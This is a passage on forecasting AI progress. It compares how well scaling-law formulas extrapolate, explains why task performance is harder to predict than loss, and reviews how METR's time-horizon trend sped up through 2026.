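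The choice of formula adds uncertainty because formulas that fit the data about equally well can differ widely in how accurately they extrapolate. *Skaling* (2026) compares formulas for the loss of language models. On one set of runs, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and a modified version both had an R² of 0.995, but the original's error was three times larger on the runs farthest from the fitted data. In another comparison, the version with the slightly higher R², 0.996 against 0.995, had almost four times the error on the farthest runs.

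*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models with only a few million parameters follow scaling laws if researchers tune each one carefully, but it advises caution in extrapolating from them.

### Why abilities are harder to predict than loss

A lower loss usually comes with better performance on tasks, but the relation can be far from linear. Suppose a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its success rate is p²⁰, which is about one in a million at p = 0.5, 1% at 0.8, 12% at 0.9 and 82% at 0.99. The model improves throughout, but a test with a few hundred questions would show almost nothing until p was about 0.8.

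*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related performance to loss. On 18 (39%), performance improved predictably, following a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate.

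The result also depended on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of answering questions in a conversation. For a given loss, the models trained on RedPajama seemed to do better when the researchers measured the loss on C4, but the models trained on C4 seemed to do better when they measured it on computer code. Both measurements were valid, but they would have led a developer to opposite conclusions about which training text to choose.

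Small differences between experiments also affected whether a trend appeared. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, performance rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices and differed in other details. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but the other found a trend over a wider range.

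Lourie and colleagues acknowledged that better methods might overcome these difficulties, and some work supports that possibility. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes earlier findings that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when researchers control the training conditions. But the problem remains across models trained in different ways. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that models with nearly identical losses can perform very differently on tasks.

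*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fitted formula with a neural network trained on the records of many public models. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for fitted logistic curves, and it worked on kinds of model that were not in its training data. This method assumes that new models will develop much as earlier ones did, instead of assuming a particular shape for the curve.

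Another approach makes hard tests easier. When small models all score close to zero, there is nothing to fit a curve to. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gave the models hints of varying strength, which raised scores enough to reveal differences between the models. It then modelled accuracy as a function of model size and hint strength, and used this to predict how larger models would do without hints. A curve fitted only to the scores without hints predicted too much progress. The method assumes that hints and size affect accuracy in related ways, which researchers can test on larger models.

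### METR's time horizons

Some forecasts extend a trend over time instead of using model size or compute. The most widely discussed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

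In March 2025, the longest horizon was about one hour, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The trend was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls it "strikingly clear" and notes that the doubling time was almost the same for tasks that models complete 80% of the time (213 days instead of 212).

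Seven-month doublings implied a horizon of about seven hours by November 2026, 20 months (2.9 doublings) later. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The forecast was too low by a factor of almost four. The starting point explains only part of the error. Kwa and colleagues also give a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and seven-month doublings from there still lead to only about 12 hours.

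METR had also changed the tasks in the meantime, so the figures of one hour and 27 hours come from different tests. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the best models were running out of tasks they couldn't do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added far longer tasks, as well as more open-ended ones.

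The horizons themselves are uncertain, so it is hard to say how much this affects the comparison. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human times. A plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all horizons are wrong by the same factor, the line on the logarithmic scale moves up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, for example if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for such an error without more data.

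Forecasters who knew about the possible acceleration did better. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but raised the central forecast to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. Within weeks, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five for its predecessor. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then judged the January forecast much too conservative. METR's November estimate of 27 hours was close to that forecast, although it used different tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.6 also had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was weak evidence about the exact pace of progress.

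Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are a likely cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI progress sped up at around the time the first of these models appeared in 2024. Developers train them partly by rewarding correct solutions, which is easiest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Kwa and colleagues had already mentioned that the trend might have accelerated since 2024, but most of the period they fitted came before the change. A developer using a scaling law can keep the training method the same from the small runs to the large one, whereas a trend over calendar time includes every change in method and spending. Extending that trend assumes that such changes will keep adding up at the same rate.

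The new doubling time may not apply to other kinds of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, but their lengths differ widely. Models also lag on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

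The 1960 population curve overestimated population growth because birth rates fell, and METR's trend underestimated the growth of AI time horizons after training methods changed. The close fit to past data did not indicate the direction of the error in either case. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027, compared with about 90 hours if growth returns to the older rate.
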